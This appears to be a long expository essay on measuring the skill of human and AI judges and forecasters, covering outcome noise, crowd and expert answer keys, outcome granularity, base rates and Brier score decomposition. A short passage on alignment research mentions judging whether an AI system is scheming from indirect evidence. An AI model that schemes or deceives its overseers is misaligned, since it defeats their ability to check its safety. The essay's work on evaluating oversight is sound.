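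When predictions are yes-or-no, outcome noise acts like label noise. For an event with a 60% chance, "yes" is the better prediction, but the outcome contradicts it 40% of the time, as if the label noise rate η were 0.4. On such events, two judges who pick the likelier side 90% and 75% of the time would be right about 58% and 55% of the time. Telling them apart would take over 4,000 questions per judge if they answered different sets.

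*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, written by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, estimates that telling consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones takes roughly 100 unique questions. The project needed nine months to collect a long enough record. In the example with p = 0.6, 100 questions would be enough only if the weak judge's forecasts were off by about 27 percentage points, so the estimate suits large differences in skill.

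All of these numbers are based on the assumption that outcomes are independent. *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* points out that they often aren't. Infection rates in several countries, for example, may depend on the same causes, so a single surprise can decide many questions. A hundred forecasts about one epidemic could therefore reveal much less about skill than a hundred forecasts about unrelated events. The paper proposes giving related questions less weight.

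### Scoring against a crowd

Another way to reduce outcome noise is to compare each forecast with a crowd's average forecast instead of with what happened. If an event's true probability is 0.6, its outcome, scored as 0 or 1, has a standard deviation of 0.49. A crowd's average might typically differ from the true probability by only about 0.1. If so, and if its errors average out to zero, telling forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5 apart would take about 30 questions instead of 750. The scores would also be available immediately.

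*Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* tested whether forecasters' ability can be measured by comparing them with the crowd instead of with outcomes. It used a simulation and a study of 894 people, who made their own forecasts and also predicted what others would forecast. In the simulation, the crowd's average was, under some conditions, a better guide to the best possible forecast than a single outcome. In the study, comparison with the crowd measured ability more efficiently than comparison with outcomes.

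But a crowd can be wrong in a consistent direction. If its average is 0.5 on questions where the true probability is 0.6, the weak judge in the example gets a perfect score and the strong judge does not. Scoring against outcomes would eventually reveal the crowd's error, but scoring more questions against the same crowd would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

A judge who can see the crowd's forecast can copy it. ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, gives some models the current prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, by the forecasting company Good Judgment, quotes the benchmark's managers as saying that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Copying gets a decent score on these questions because ForecastBench scores them by outcomes,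 but it would get a perfect score if the market price were the answer key.

Market prices are still hard to beat. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed the ForecastBench results available on 11 August 2026. Among the forecasters with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the market price they were given. None clearly beat it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested. A market price may therefore be a good answer key for ranking ordinary judges, but using it would penalise any judge who knew better than the market.

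### When experts disagree

Many oversight questions have no outcome to check answers against, so the answer key has to come from expert opinion. If the experts disagree, researchers often average their marks, which can penalise a judge who sides with a reasonable minority.

This happened with three essays from a mock Thai bar examination. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 AI judges marked the same 15 answers. Each examiner and AI judge had the question, the official marking rules, a model answer and the candidate's essay.

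The three disputed essays reached the right conclusion but did not cite the section of the law that settled the case. The rules allow 0 to 1 marks for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but they don't cover missing citations.

| Disputed essay | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.0 |
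| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 4.8 |

If the answer key is the average of the examiners' marks, a judge who marks exactly like Examiner A is off by 3.7 marks per essay, one who marks like B by 1.6, and one who marks like C by 2.1. A judge who gives every essay a 5 is off by only 0.2 and would look the most accurate, even though no examiner gave any of these essays a 5.

None of the AI judges reproduced Examiner A's reading. On the disputed essays, 22 of the 26 gave average marks in or near the range used by B and C, and three had averages between that range and A's marks. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to A, with an average of 2.3, but it gave one of the essays 5.5. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that choosing an AI judge by its agreement with the panel would filter out any that marked as A did.

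High agreement among AI judges can hide such a dispute. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, with 1 being perfect and 0 what chance would produce. Across the 15 answers, it was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for three leading AI judges. Without the three disputed essays, the figures were 0.73 and 0.79, so nearly all of the difference came from one question that the rules didn't settle.

AI judges' scores correlated with the examiners' scores about as well as the examiners' scores correlated with each other. Claude 4.6 Opus correlated with examiners A, B and C at 0.59, 0.74 and 0.72, while pairs of examiners correlated at 0.43 to 0.75. But when Akarajaradwong and colleagues ranked all 29 judges by their average correlation with the rest, the examiners came 22nd, 24th and 27th, so an answer key based on the whole group's consensus would make the certified experts look like weak judges.

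The study also provides a small test of whether stronger judges score better against such a key. Eight of the models had also sat the exam, and examiners marked their essays without knowing that any were by AI. GPT-5.4 Pro earned 16 marks out of 30 and Grok 4.1 Fast earned 8. As judges, their average correlations with B and C were nearly the same, at 0.59 and 0.62. The gap in essay marks may not reflect a gap in judging ability, because writing a good legal essay takes knowledge that a judge with the model answer may not need.

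Fifteen answers are too few to settle this, and the case for a minority reading rests on one examiner and one question. Examiner A also gave a fourth essay on that question 0 marks, while B and C gave it 4 and 3, so A may just have been strict. More examiners would help show how common A's view is, but only a change in the rules could make it right or wrong.

### Preferences that are hard to write down

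Experts may also agree about what is good without being able to explain why. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how common this is. They collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts, such as which papers a conference accepted, which code changes a project adopted and which stories readers voted for.

They call a part of preference verifiable if a program can check it, for example by running tests on code, and articulable if it can be put into written criteria for a language model to apply, such as whether every step of a proof is justified. To estimate the tacit part, they trained a model directly on the texts and people's preferences and measured how much better it predicted those preferences than the programs and criteria did.

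The main score is the chance that a method ranks a text people preferred above one they did not, so guessing scores 0.5. For stories on a Reddit writing forum, programs and written criteria together scored 0.665, and the fully trained model scored 0.792. The programs and criteria thus captured 0.165 of the model's 0.292 above guessing, or 57%. In academic peer review, they captured 64% for prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. They captured at least 85% in coding, mathematics, journalism and law as a whole, but the share they did not capture reached 28% on individual coding tasks and 26% on individual mathematics tasks.

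A written marking scheme could therefore make judges tie by leaving out the part of the judgement they differ on. Spangher and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge applying the same criteria would raise the score by at most 0.031, far less than the 0.127 that full training added for the Reddit stories. They did not compare strong and weak judges directly, so this is only indirect evidence that splitting a judgement into criteria, as Looram and colleagues did, can narrow the gap between judges without making the weak judge better at the original task.

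The unexplained part is also not necessarily expertise. Spangher and colleagues tested several other explanations, including hidden clues in the data and poorly written criteria, but do not claim to have shown that the remainder is tacit knowledge. Preference can also differ from correctness. On a mathematics forum, automated correctness checks scored at most 0.55 at predicting which answers were accepted, barely better than guessing. A judge who predicts a field's preferences well may understand good work or just know what is fashionable.

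### Judgement calls in alignment research

Experts may be systematically wrong about some AI safety questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* calls these hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is consistently flawed. The paper cites the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance through which light was supposed to travel. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted it despite a lack of evidence. A panel of them would have marked down a judge who doubted it, and averaging more of their opinions would not have helped.

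Physicists had experiments to correct the mistake. The most direct test of alignment would be to deploy a powerful system and see whether it caused serious harm, which would be far too dangerous. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence and decide how much they can conclude from it.

Breaking the problem into smaller questions does not remove these decisions. Judging the relevance of a single experiment is a small part of a full safety assessment, but experts could still disagree about it. According to the paper, such a breakdown is useful as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, and how often that is true in alignment research is an open question.

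Suppose ten papers each suggest that a system is not scheming. Together they are strong evidence if their possible errors are unrelated, but they may be little stronger than a single paper if all ten depend on the same doubtful theory of how models behave. A judge who misses this shared dependence could assess every paper correctly and still be far too confident in the combined conclusion. An answer key that covered only the separate papers would not reveal the mistake.

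The paper suggests two substitutes that do have an answer key. The first is a sandwiching task, for which specialists supply the key. The second is to give a model the records of a research project completed after the model's training data ends, and see whether it can work out the result. The second would test judgement on real research, but it would bring back outcome noise, because a sensible prediction about an experiment can still turn out wrong.

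## Outcome granularity: picking a winner, ranking, or estimating an amount

A judge forecasting an experiment that compares methods of getting people to work harder could pick the better of two methods, rank all of them, or estimate how much work each will produce. These answers differ in outcome granularity, which is how much detail they give about the outcome. Experts may have a clear lead over non-experts when forecasts are scored on amounts but no lead when the same forecasts are scored on order.

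### Forecasts of an effort experiment

This happened when DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academics and non-experts to forecast an experiment on motivation. In the experiment, 9,861 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes and earned a point for each pair. The experiment had 18 versions, or treatments, with slightly different instructions. For example, one treatment paid an extra 4 cents for every 100 points, while another offered no bonus but asked workers to try as hard as they could.

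The forecasters saw the average scores from three treatments: 1,521 points with no bonus, 2,029 with a bonus of 1 cent per 100 points, and 2,175 with 10 cents per 100 points. They then used a slider running from 1,000 to 2,500 to estimate the average score in each of the other 15 treatments. The table gives each group's average absolute error in points and the rank correlation between its forecasts and the results. The online workers in the table had not taken part in the experiment.

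| Forecasters | Error, individuals | Rank correlation, individuals | Error, group average | Rank correlation, group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 academics | 169 | 0.41 | 93 | 0.83 |
| 147 PhD students | 168 | 0.48 | 92 | 0.86 |
| 158 undergraduates | 188 | 0.45 | 88 | 0.87 |
| 160 MBA students | 198 | 0.37 | 101 | 0.71 |
| 762 online workers | 272 | 0.42 | 147 | 0.95 |

Individual academics were about 100 points closer to the truth than individual online workers, but they ranked the treatments no better. Only the PhD students' individual rankings differed significantly from the academics', and they were slightly better. When DellaVigna and Pope averaged the online workers' forecasts, the resulting order was almost perfect. Random samples of 208 online workers still had an average correlation of 0.94, so the larger number of online workers doesn't explain this result.

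These figures come from the April 2017 version of the study. The group correlations of 0.95 and 0.83 also appear in DellaVigna and Pope's 2016 working paper. The abstract of the 2018 journal version gives no correlations but states the same conclusion, that experts did better than non-experts except at ranking the treatments.

DellaVigna and Pope originally planned to measure errors in points and added rank correlation after people at their seminars suggested it. They worked out the rankings from the forecasters' estimates, so the study can't show how well the forecasters would have ranked the treatments if asked directly.

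The answer key seems reliable, though. In *Stability of Experimental Results* (2022), DellaVigna and Pope repeated the experiment and found nearly the same results. Four of the 15 treatments had averages between 1,883 and 1,918 points, with standard errors of 26 to 29, so their true order is uncertain. But a forecaster who reversed those four and ranked everything else correctly would still have a rank correlation of 0.96. The online workers' average forecast was therefore about as close to the right order as anyone could expect.

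### Knowing the level and knowing the order

The online workers' main mistake was guessing too low on almost everything. A quarter of them predicted an overall average at least 200 points below the true one, while almost none of the academics were that far off. DellaVigna and Pope suggest that the position of the sliders may have contributed. They also cite psychological research suggesting that people compare things more easily than they judge absolute size.

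Squared errors make it possible to separate the two kinds of mistake:

mean squared error = (level error)² + variance of the errors.

The level error is how far the forecasts are too high or too low on average. The variance is the error left after correcting for that average, and it reflects mistakes about the differences between treatments.

The online workers' average forecast had a mean squared error of 23,660. DellaVigna and Pope's statistical model implies that their forecasts were about 139 points too low on average, and 139² is roughly 19,300, or about 80% of the total. The academics' average forecast had a mean squared error of 12,606 and was only 41 points too low on average, which accounts for about 13% of their error. Taking the square root of what remains gives a typical error of 66 points for the online workers and 105 for the academics, so the online workers were more accurate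 after correcting for how low each group's forecasts were on average. The academics' largest mistake was about a bonus of 1 cent per 1,000 points, where their average forecast was 1,657 points but workers scored 1,883.

Imagine two more forecasters. The first is 139 points too low on every treatment but gets every difference between treatments right. The second averages the three results given in the survey and answers 1,908 for every treatment.

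| Question | 139 points too low each time | 1,908 every time |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two treatments did better? | All 105 pairs right | Has to guess |
| Did the treatment average over 2,000 points? | 12 of 15 right | 10 of 15 right |
| How many points did it average? | Off by 139 | Off by 129 |

The second forecaster has no idea which treatments work but has the smaller error in points. An error of 129 is also lower than the average individual's error in all five groups, including the academics. A low error in points may therefore come from cautious guesses near a sensible average.

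The middle row shows that a coarse question doesn't necessarily remove the effect of the level. A judge who guesses low will wrongly predict that some treatments fall short of 2,000 points, but the error cancels out when the same judge compares two treatments. A developer comparing a strong judge with a weak one should therefore check whether a yes-or-no question uses a fixed threshold or a comparison.

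The same problem affects the selection of judges. DellaVigna and Pope used the treatment that paid 4 cents per 100 points as a screening question, because forecasters could estimate its result from the 1-cent and 10-cent results. Online workers who came 100 points closer on this question came about 31 points closer on the others, and academics came about 10 points closer. The question was less useful for predicting who would rank the treatments well, partly because people who did well on it tended to make higher forecasts overall, which reduced their error in estimating amounts without improving their rankings.

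AI judges that award marks may differ in the same way. If a judge is stricter than the answer key by the same amount on every essay, it will rank the essays perfectly even though its marks are wrong. Subtracting each judge's average error before comparing judges would show whether they differ in more than strictness.

Giving non-experts a better starting point may not be enough to correct their estimates of an amount. For *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026) asked 127 economics professors and a representative sample of German adults to predict what share of survey respondents would support higher school spending. The true share was 77%. The professors' average forecast was 65%, and the non-experts' was 47%. Another group of non-experts learned that support had been 78% in a similar survey in 2019, but their average forecast was only 53%.

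The professors were also better at predicting how much support would change when people learned what schools currently spent. This is compatible with the ranking results. A change is a comparison, but forecasters had to estimate its size, and someone can know which of two groups will be more supportive without knowing by how much.

Mistakes about size are also common in other forecasts of research results. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but their average forecasts predicted well which effects would be larger. Academics were only slightly more accurate than non-academics.

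### What coarse recording discards

Level errors can create a gap between judges who understand the differences equally well, and coarse recording can hide a real gap.

Suppose an outcome Y follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and researchers record only whether it is above a cut-off, z. Let B be 1 if Y is above z and 0 otherwise, let p be the share of outcomes above the cut-off, and let q = 1 − p. The covariance of Y and B is φ(z), the height of the normal curve at the cut-off, and the standard deviation of B is √(pq). The correlation between the exact outcome and the coarse one is therefore

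φ(z) / √(pq).

If a judge's average forecast rises linearly with the outcome, the judge's correlation with B is its correlation with Y multiplied by this factor. For an even split, z = 0 and φ(z) = 0.399, so the factor is 0.399/0.5 = 0.80. For a 90/10 split, z = 1.28 and φ(z) = 0.1755, so the factor is 0.1755/0.3 = 0.585.

A similar calculation gives the factor for finer groups if each group's score is the average outcome within it. The factor below applies to a ranking when there are many outcomes.

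| What researchers record | Share of the correlation that remains |
|---|---|
| Position in a full ranking | 0.98 |
| Which of five equal groups | 0.95 |
| Which of three equal groups | 0.89 |
| Above or below the middle | 0.80 |
| Top 20% or not | 0.70 |
| Top 10% or not | 0.585 |

Most of the loss comes from using only two categories. Sorting outcomes into three groups would recover almost half of what an even two-way split loses. These factors cover only a judge's ability to tell outcomes apart, because correlation is unaffected by whether the judge's estimates are too high or too low overall.

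Splitting exact outcomes into two categories shrinks both judges' correlations by the same factor, so the gap between them shrinks by that factor too. If a strong judge's forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 with the exact outcomes and a weak judge's have a correlation of 0.4, an even split reduces these to 0.48 and 0.32, and a 90/10 split to 0.35 and 0.23. With separate questions for each judge and the usual 80% power, detecting the gap takes roughly 220 questions per judge with exact outcomes, 400 with an even split and 1,000 with a 90/10 split. With a 90/10 split, a judge can also be right 90% of the time by always giving the common answer.

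This loss may help explain why cheap AI judges tied with frontier models when they passed or failed mathematical proofs but fell behind when they ranked them. Which question separates judges better depends on where they differ, however. If a strong judge is better only at telling excellent proofs from good ones, its advantage won't show up under a pass mark that both kinds exceed. Pass or fail is the right question when the strong judge is better only at spotting proofs that narrowly fail, since a ranking of the best proofs would leave those out.

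In the effort experiment, an extreme case, all 15 treatments produced more points than the treatment with no bonus. If DellaVigna and Pope had asked only whether each treatment would beat the one with no bonus, anyone who answered yes every time would have got a perfect score.

### Quantile and probability forecasts

A forecaster can describe uncertainty about a numerical outcome in two common ways. In a probability forecast, the researcher divides the possible values into ranges and the forecaster gives each range a probability. In a quantile forecast, the researcher fixes the probabilities and the forecaster supplies the values. For example, the forecaster might name an exchange rate such that the actual rate has a 25% chance of being at or below it.

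Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (2024), compared these formats using data from 1,147 people who completed five forecasting surveys. One question was how many Russian rubles the US dollar would be worth at the close on 31 May 2024. In the probability format, people gave a probability for each of five ranges: below 80, three ranges of five rubles each, and 95 or above. In the quantile format, they gave the values at 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%.

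Each person answered the same two sets of questions in the first and last surveys, but with the formats swapped, so their two scores in each format came from different questions. The correlation between those two scores was 0.58 for quantile forecasts and 0.26 for probability forecasts. Accuracy in the three surveys in between predicted accuracy in the first and last surveys with an out-of-sample R² of 0.66 for quantile forecasts and 0.17 for probability forecasts.

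The poster for *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* describes 30 questions, in five sets of six, but the abstract of the preprint with the same title gives 36. The numbers of participants and surveys match, and the discrepancy does not affect the comparison between formats.

Zhu and colleagues also used Cronbach's alpha, where 1 means perfect consistency, to measure how consistently the six questions in each set distinguished between the same people. Alpha ranged from 0.54 to 0.76 for quantile forecasts and from 0.06 to 0.56 for probability forecasts, so the probability format was adequate for some sets and almost useless for others.

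Researchers need more people to compare groups when a test is less reliable. In standard test theory, the observed difference in ability, measured in standard deviations, is the true difference multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability. If we treat the two correlations as reliabilities, researchers using six questions would need about 27 people per group with quantile forecasts (0.58) and 60 with probability forecasts (0.26) to detect a true difference of one standard deviation between experts and novices.

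Simulations suggest two reasons why the probability format does worse. When the outcome lands where most people expected it, the scores are good and close together. If two forecasters both put all their probability on 90 to 95 rubles, they get the same score, even if one expected 91 and the other 94. When the outcome lands somewhere unexpected, a poor forecaster who put an extreme probability on that range may get a perfect score by luck.

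According to the preprint's abstract, mistakes and signs of confusion were also more common in the quantile format. Participants' five values should have risen with the percentages, but some participants gave them in reverse order, and others, who may have been trying to draw a bell curve, gave values that rose and then fell.

Confusion could also explain some of the format's apparent reliability. A person who misunderstands the instructions in every survey will get consistently bad scores, which makes the test look reliable without measuring forecasting ability. Confusion is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the quantile format also identified skill with fewer questions in the simulations, where nobody could misread the instructions. Researchers could check by removing people who gave impossible answers and recalculating the correlations.

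Asking for a fuller answer can also change which group looks better. In Spence's 1996 study, the experts did better on best estimates but worse on ranges. A quantile question that scored the whole forecast would reflect both.

### Two measures of research skill

The choice of scale can also change how quickly one group seems to be catching up with another. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model or human chose the experiments and interpreted the results, but the same AI coding agent ran the experiments every time. Each run had up to 40 hours of computing time on one graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

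Each run received two scores. One measures the final result, with 0 for a trivial solution and 1 for the expert baseline. The other measures compute efficiency. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a result that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

Whether progress appears to have sped up depends on the scale. The efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months from then on (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), which is more than four times as fast. Their final scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period from 2023 to 2026, with no significant acceleration.

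Diminishing returns can make efficiency rise much faster than the final score. Suppose each doubling of computing time adds 0.1 to the final score, and the expert reaches 1.0 after 40 hours. A model that finishes at 0.9 has taken 40 hours to reach what the expert reached in 20, so its efficiency is 0.5. A later model that finishes at 1.1 passed 1.0 after 20 hours, so its efficiency is 2. Efficiency has quadrupled, while the final score has risen by 22%.

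The same arithmetic could make efficiency accelerate even if final scores grew at a steady rate. A rise from 0.25 to 0.5 adds 0.25 to the score, while a rise from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.5 and so corresponds to twice as many doublings of computing time. This may explain some of the break in December 2025, but real tasks do not follow such a simple curve, and Jaffe and Sherburn's method is more complicated because it compares older models with older reference models.

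Efficiency is the better scale for estimating how much computing time a model would save, and the final score is better for someone who needs the best possible result. Neither scale measures a single model precisely. Opus 5.5, the best model, had an efficiency of 2.3 relative to the experts, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trends than in the figures for individual models.

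Models also predicted the numerical results of 1,173 experiments from these runs. Each error is divided by the typical change between earlier scores in the same run. Predicting that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.608, while chance variation alone would give at least 0.211. Models have closed about half of this gap, and their error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. This looks much slower than the growth in efficiency, but a researcher may be able to choose good experiments by predicting only which will do best. Scoring the same predictions by whether they put the experiments in the right order would test this.

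### When a ranking is enough

Many decisions require only a choice between options. *Devin G. Pope Says Expert Advice Isn't Always Better* gives the example of a company choosing a website design, where non-experts may give advice as accurate as an expert's. In the effort experiment, the average forecast of five randomly chosen online workers had a typical rank correlation of 0.68 with the results, compared with 0.41 for a single academic. A company that only needs to know which treatment will work best would do better to ask the five workers than the academic.

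One academic's advice would be fairly unreliable even for choosing between two options. If forecasts and results are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.41 means getting about 64% of pairs in the right order. This is close to the result in Otis's *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, where 65% of individual experts picked the better of two policies.

A ranking is no longer enough when the options have different costs. Workers offered 80 cents for reaching 2,000 points averaged 2,188 points, while those offered 40 cents for the same target averaged 2,136. The larger bonus ranks higher, but an employer would have to decide whether an extra 52 points was worth up to 40 cents more per worker. That decision requires only the difference between the two averages. The academics' average forecasts were 2,007 and 1,955, each 181 points too low, so the difference between them was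 exactly right.

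## Base rates: when a constant guess scores as well as an expert

Suppose a developer asks judges whether each of 1,000 answers contains a serious error, and 100 of them do. A judge who always says no is right 90% of the time. A careful judge who finds 60 of the 100 errors and wrongly flags 27 of the 900 sound answers (3%) is right on 60 + 873 = 933 answers, or 93.3%.

The judge who always says no has found nothing, yet the two are only about 3 points apart. Let b be the base rate of "yes" (here 0.1), s the share of yes cases a judge catches, and t the share of no cases the judge gets right. Then

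accuracy = bs + (1 − b)t.

Catching 60% of the errors adds only 0.1 × 60 = 6 points to the careful judge's accuracy, and false alarms subtract 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points.

### Balanced accuracy and macro-F1

Balanced accuracy, (s + t)/2, gives the two classes equal weight. The judge who always says no gets (0% + 100%)/2 = 50%, and the careful judge gets (60% + 97%)/2 = 78.5%, so the gap between them grows from 3.3 points to 28.5.

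Macro-F1, which some debate experiments use, also takes account of how often a verdict can be trusted. For each class, precision is the share of the judge's verdicts for that class that are right, and recall is the share of the class that the judge finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The careful judge's precision on errors is 60/87, or 69%, and its recall is 60%, which gives an F1 of 0.64. Its F1 on sound answers is 0.96, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.80.

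The two scores can conflict. The table also includes a suspicious judge, who finds 70% of the errors but wrongly flags 10% of the sound answers.

| Judge | Errors found | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says no | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 90.0% | 50.0% | 0.47 |
| Careful | 60 of 100 | 27 of 900 | 93.3% | 78.5% | 0.80 |
| Suspicious | 70 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 88.0% | 80.0% | 0.73 |

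The suspicious judge ranks first on balanced accuracy, although it finds only ten more errors and raises 63 more false alarms. With nine sound answers for every flawed one, balanced accuracy gives a missed error nine times the weight of a false alarm. That weighting may be right for a developer who fears rewarding bad work, but a developer can use balanced accuracy without having chosen it.

Macro-F1 has a different weakness because it changes with the base rate. If half of the answers contained errors and both judges kept the same values of s and t, the suspicious judge would score 0.80 and the careful judge 0.78, reversing their order. Macro-F1 scores from studies with different base rates are therefore hard to compare.

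Researchers can also balance the test set itself, by dropping sound answers until half of the set is flawed. Plain accuracy then equals balanced accuracy, and a judge who always says no gets only 50%. But the result can badly misstate how the judge will perform in use:

| Share of answers with errors | Careful judge's flags that are right | Careful judge's accuracy | Accuracy of always saying no |
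|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 78.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 69% | 93.3% | 90% |
| 1% | 17% | 96.6% | 99% |

If 1% of answers in use contain errors, five out of six of the careful judge's flags will be false alarms, and the judge will make more mistakes than one who never flags anything. A developer who saw only the balanced test would instead expect nearly every flag to be right. The flags could still be worth having if someone can check them with little effort.

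Stated probabilities need adjusting too. When half of the answers contain an error and a judge correctly gives one answer an 80% chance of containing one, the odds are 4 to 1. At a base rate of 10%, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 9, or 31%. Judges may also say yes more or less readily once they notice that errors are rare, which would change s and t.

### Skill and the parts of a Brier score

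For probability forecasts, the equivalent of always saying no is to state the base rate every time. As Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, the expected Brier score of this constant forecast is b(1 − b). A skill score measures how far a forecaster improves on it:

skill = 1 − Brier score / (b(1 − b)).

Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, the constant forecast has a skill of 0, and forecasts worse than the constant have negative skill.

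Paleka and colleagues describe a set of 100 questions, each asking whether a particular cardinal will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. Neither forecaster gives any cardinal more than 50%, so if we turn the forecasts into yes-or-no verdicts, both say no to every cardinal and tie at 99% accuracy and 50% balanced accuracy. But the first forecaster's Brier score is 0.0099 and the second's is 0.0085, which gives the second a skill of about 14% relative to the first.

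Splitting the Brier score into three parts shows where the improvement comes from. Put forecasts with similar probabilities into groups. Let N be the total number of forecasts, nₖ the number in group k, fₖ their average probability and oₖ the share of those events that happened. Then, apart from small differences within groups,

Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − b)² + b(1 − b).

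The first term is calibration error, the distance between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The second is resolution, which is how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Higher resolution lowers the score. The last is uncertainty, which depends only on the base rate and is the same for every forecaster.

The sum is 0 − 0 + 0.0099 for the forecaster who gives every cardinal 1%, and 0.0005 − 0.0019 + 0.0099 for the one who picks front-runners. Ranking the two by calibration alone would put the less useful forecaster first. Resolution alone can also mislead, because it ignores direction. A forecaster who says 90% when events happen 10% of the time, and 10% when they happen 90% of the time, has excellent resolution even though the forecasts are terrible. Calibration and resolution both depend on how the analyst groups the forecasts.

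When a question set mixes common and rare events, a forecaster can show skill just by knowing which kind each question is. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. The overall base rate is 27.5%, and forecasting that for every question gives a Brier score of about 0.199. A forecaster who answers 50% or 5% according to the kind of question scores 0.149, which is a skill of 25%, even if they cannot tell any two questions of the same kind apart.

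The rare events also count for little in the average. A forecaster who predicted all of them perfectly but knew nothing about the others would score 0.125. One who knew nothing about the rare events but cut the error on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15 would score about 0.10 and appear better. If the rare events are the dangerous ones, the wrong judge will get the better average, so scoring the two kinds of question separately is better.

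### Two reasons for a tie

An expert can score about the same as a constant guess when the base rate is close to 0% or 100%. If an event happens 2% of the time, always saying 2% gives a Brier score of about 0.02, and even a perfect forecaster can improve on that by only 0.02. The two can also tie when outcomes are too noisy to predict. If nobody can do better than saying 50% on evenly split questions, the expert and the constant guess both get a poor score of 0.25.

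A high score for the constant forecast suggests that a question is easy, but a low score doesn't prove that it is hard, because someone who knows the subject may find an evenly split question easy. For example, half of all whole numbers are even, but anyone who sees a number's last digit can tell whether it is.

In *WORLDCUP ARENA*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) asked six frontier models to predict all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup as a win for either side or a draw. The models averaged 63.9% accuracy, while always picking the bookmaker's favourite would have scored 64.4%. The models picked the favourite in 86% to 90% of matches, which left little room to do better or worse than that baseline. They also predicted only 8 to 14 draws each, while 27 occurred, a weakness that barely shows in plain accuracy.

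In the round of 32, where many matches were lopsided, the models averaged 86.5% accuracy and the favourites won 81.2% of the time. In the last four matches, only two of the models' 24 picks were right, and the favourite never won within 90 minutes. Wang and colleagues note that the models had the most information about the teams by then. The results fit the idea that close matches are hard for everyone, but with only four matches, they could also be bad luck.

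### Political experts and simple rules

The best-known comparison of experts with simple rules is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), for which experts forecast political and economic events over almost 20 years. According to Collins, in a piece also titled *Expert Political judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and forecasters divided ten points among them. Tetlock scored calibration and what this section calls resolution.

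The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience, but they barely did better than giving each outcome an equal chance, which Tetlock compared to a chimpanzee throwing darts. Experts forecasting outside their own field did about as well as those forecasting within it. Berkeley undergraduates did worse than the experts. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the average expert also did slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same.

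So the questions separated experts from students, but not specialists from other experts. The extrapolation rules suggest that much of what was predictable came from knowing that things usually continue as they are. If the status quo holds in half of all cases, a rule that always predicts it will be right 50% of the time, while random guessing among three outcomes will be right 33% of the time. An expert who looks for reasons to expect change can easily lose that advantage.

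The experts' average score also hides a difference between two groups. Tetlock called experts who applied one big idea to everything hedgehogs, and those who drew on many smaller ideas foxes. Foxes did better on both calibration and resolution. When events surprised them, foxes changed their forecasts by about 59% as much as probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. Cato Unbound describes one group of experts that would have lost badly to the dart-thrower and another that sometimes beat even the extrapolation rules.

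The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had deliberately chosen difficult and controversial questions and screened out "dumb" ones. On Econlib (2007), Caplan called the questions too hard for experts and too easy for chimps, meaning random guessers. The three answer options had already excluded absurd forecasts, such as economic growth of a million per cent. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, accepts much of this but points out that the experts still compare poorly with the extrapolation rules, which faced the same questions. Caplan's objection explains why Tetlock's results understate what experts know in general, but it doesn't excuse their performance on questions where a simple rule did better.

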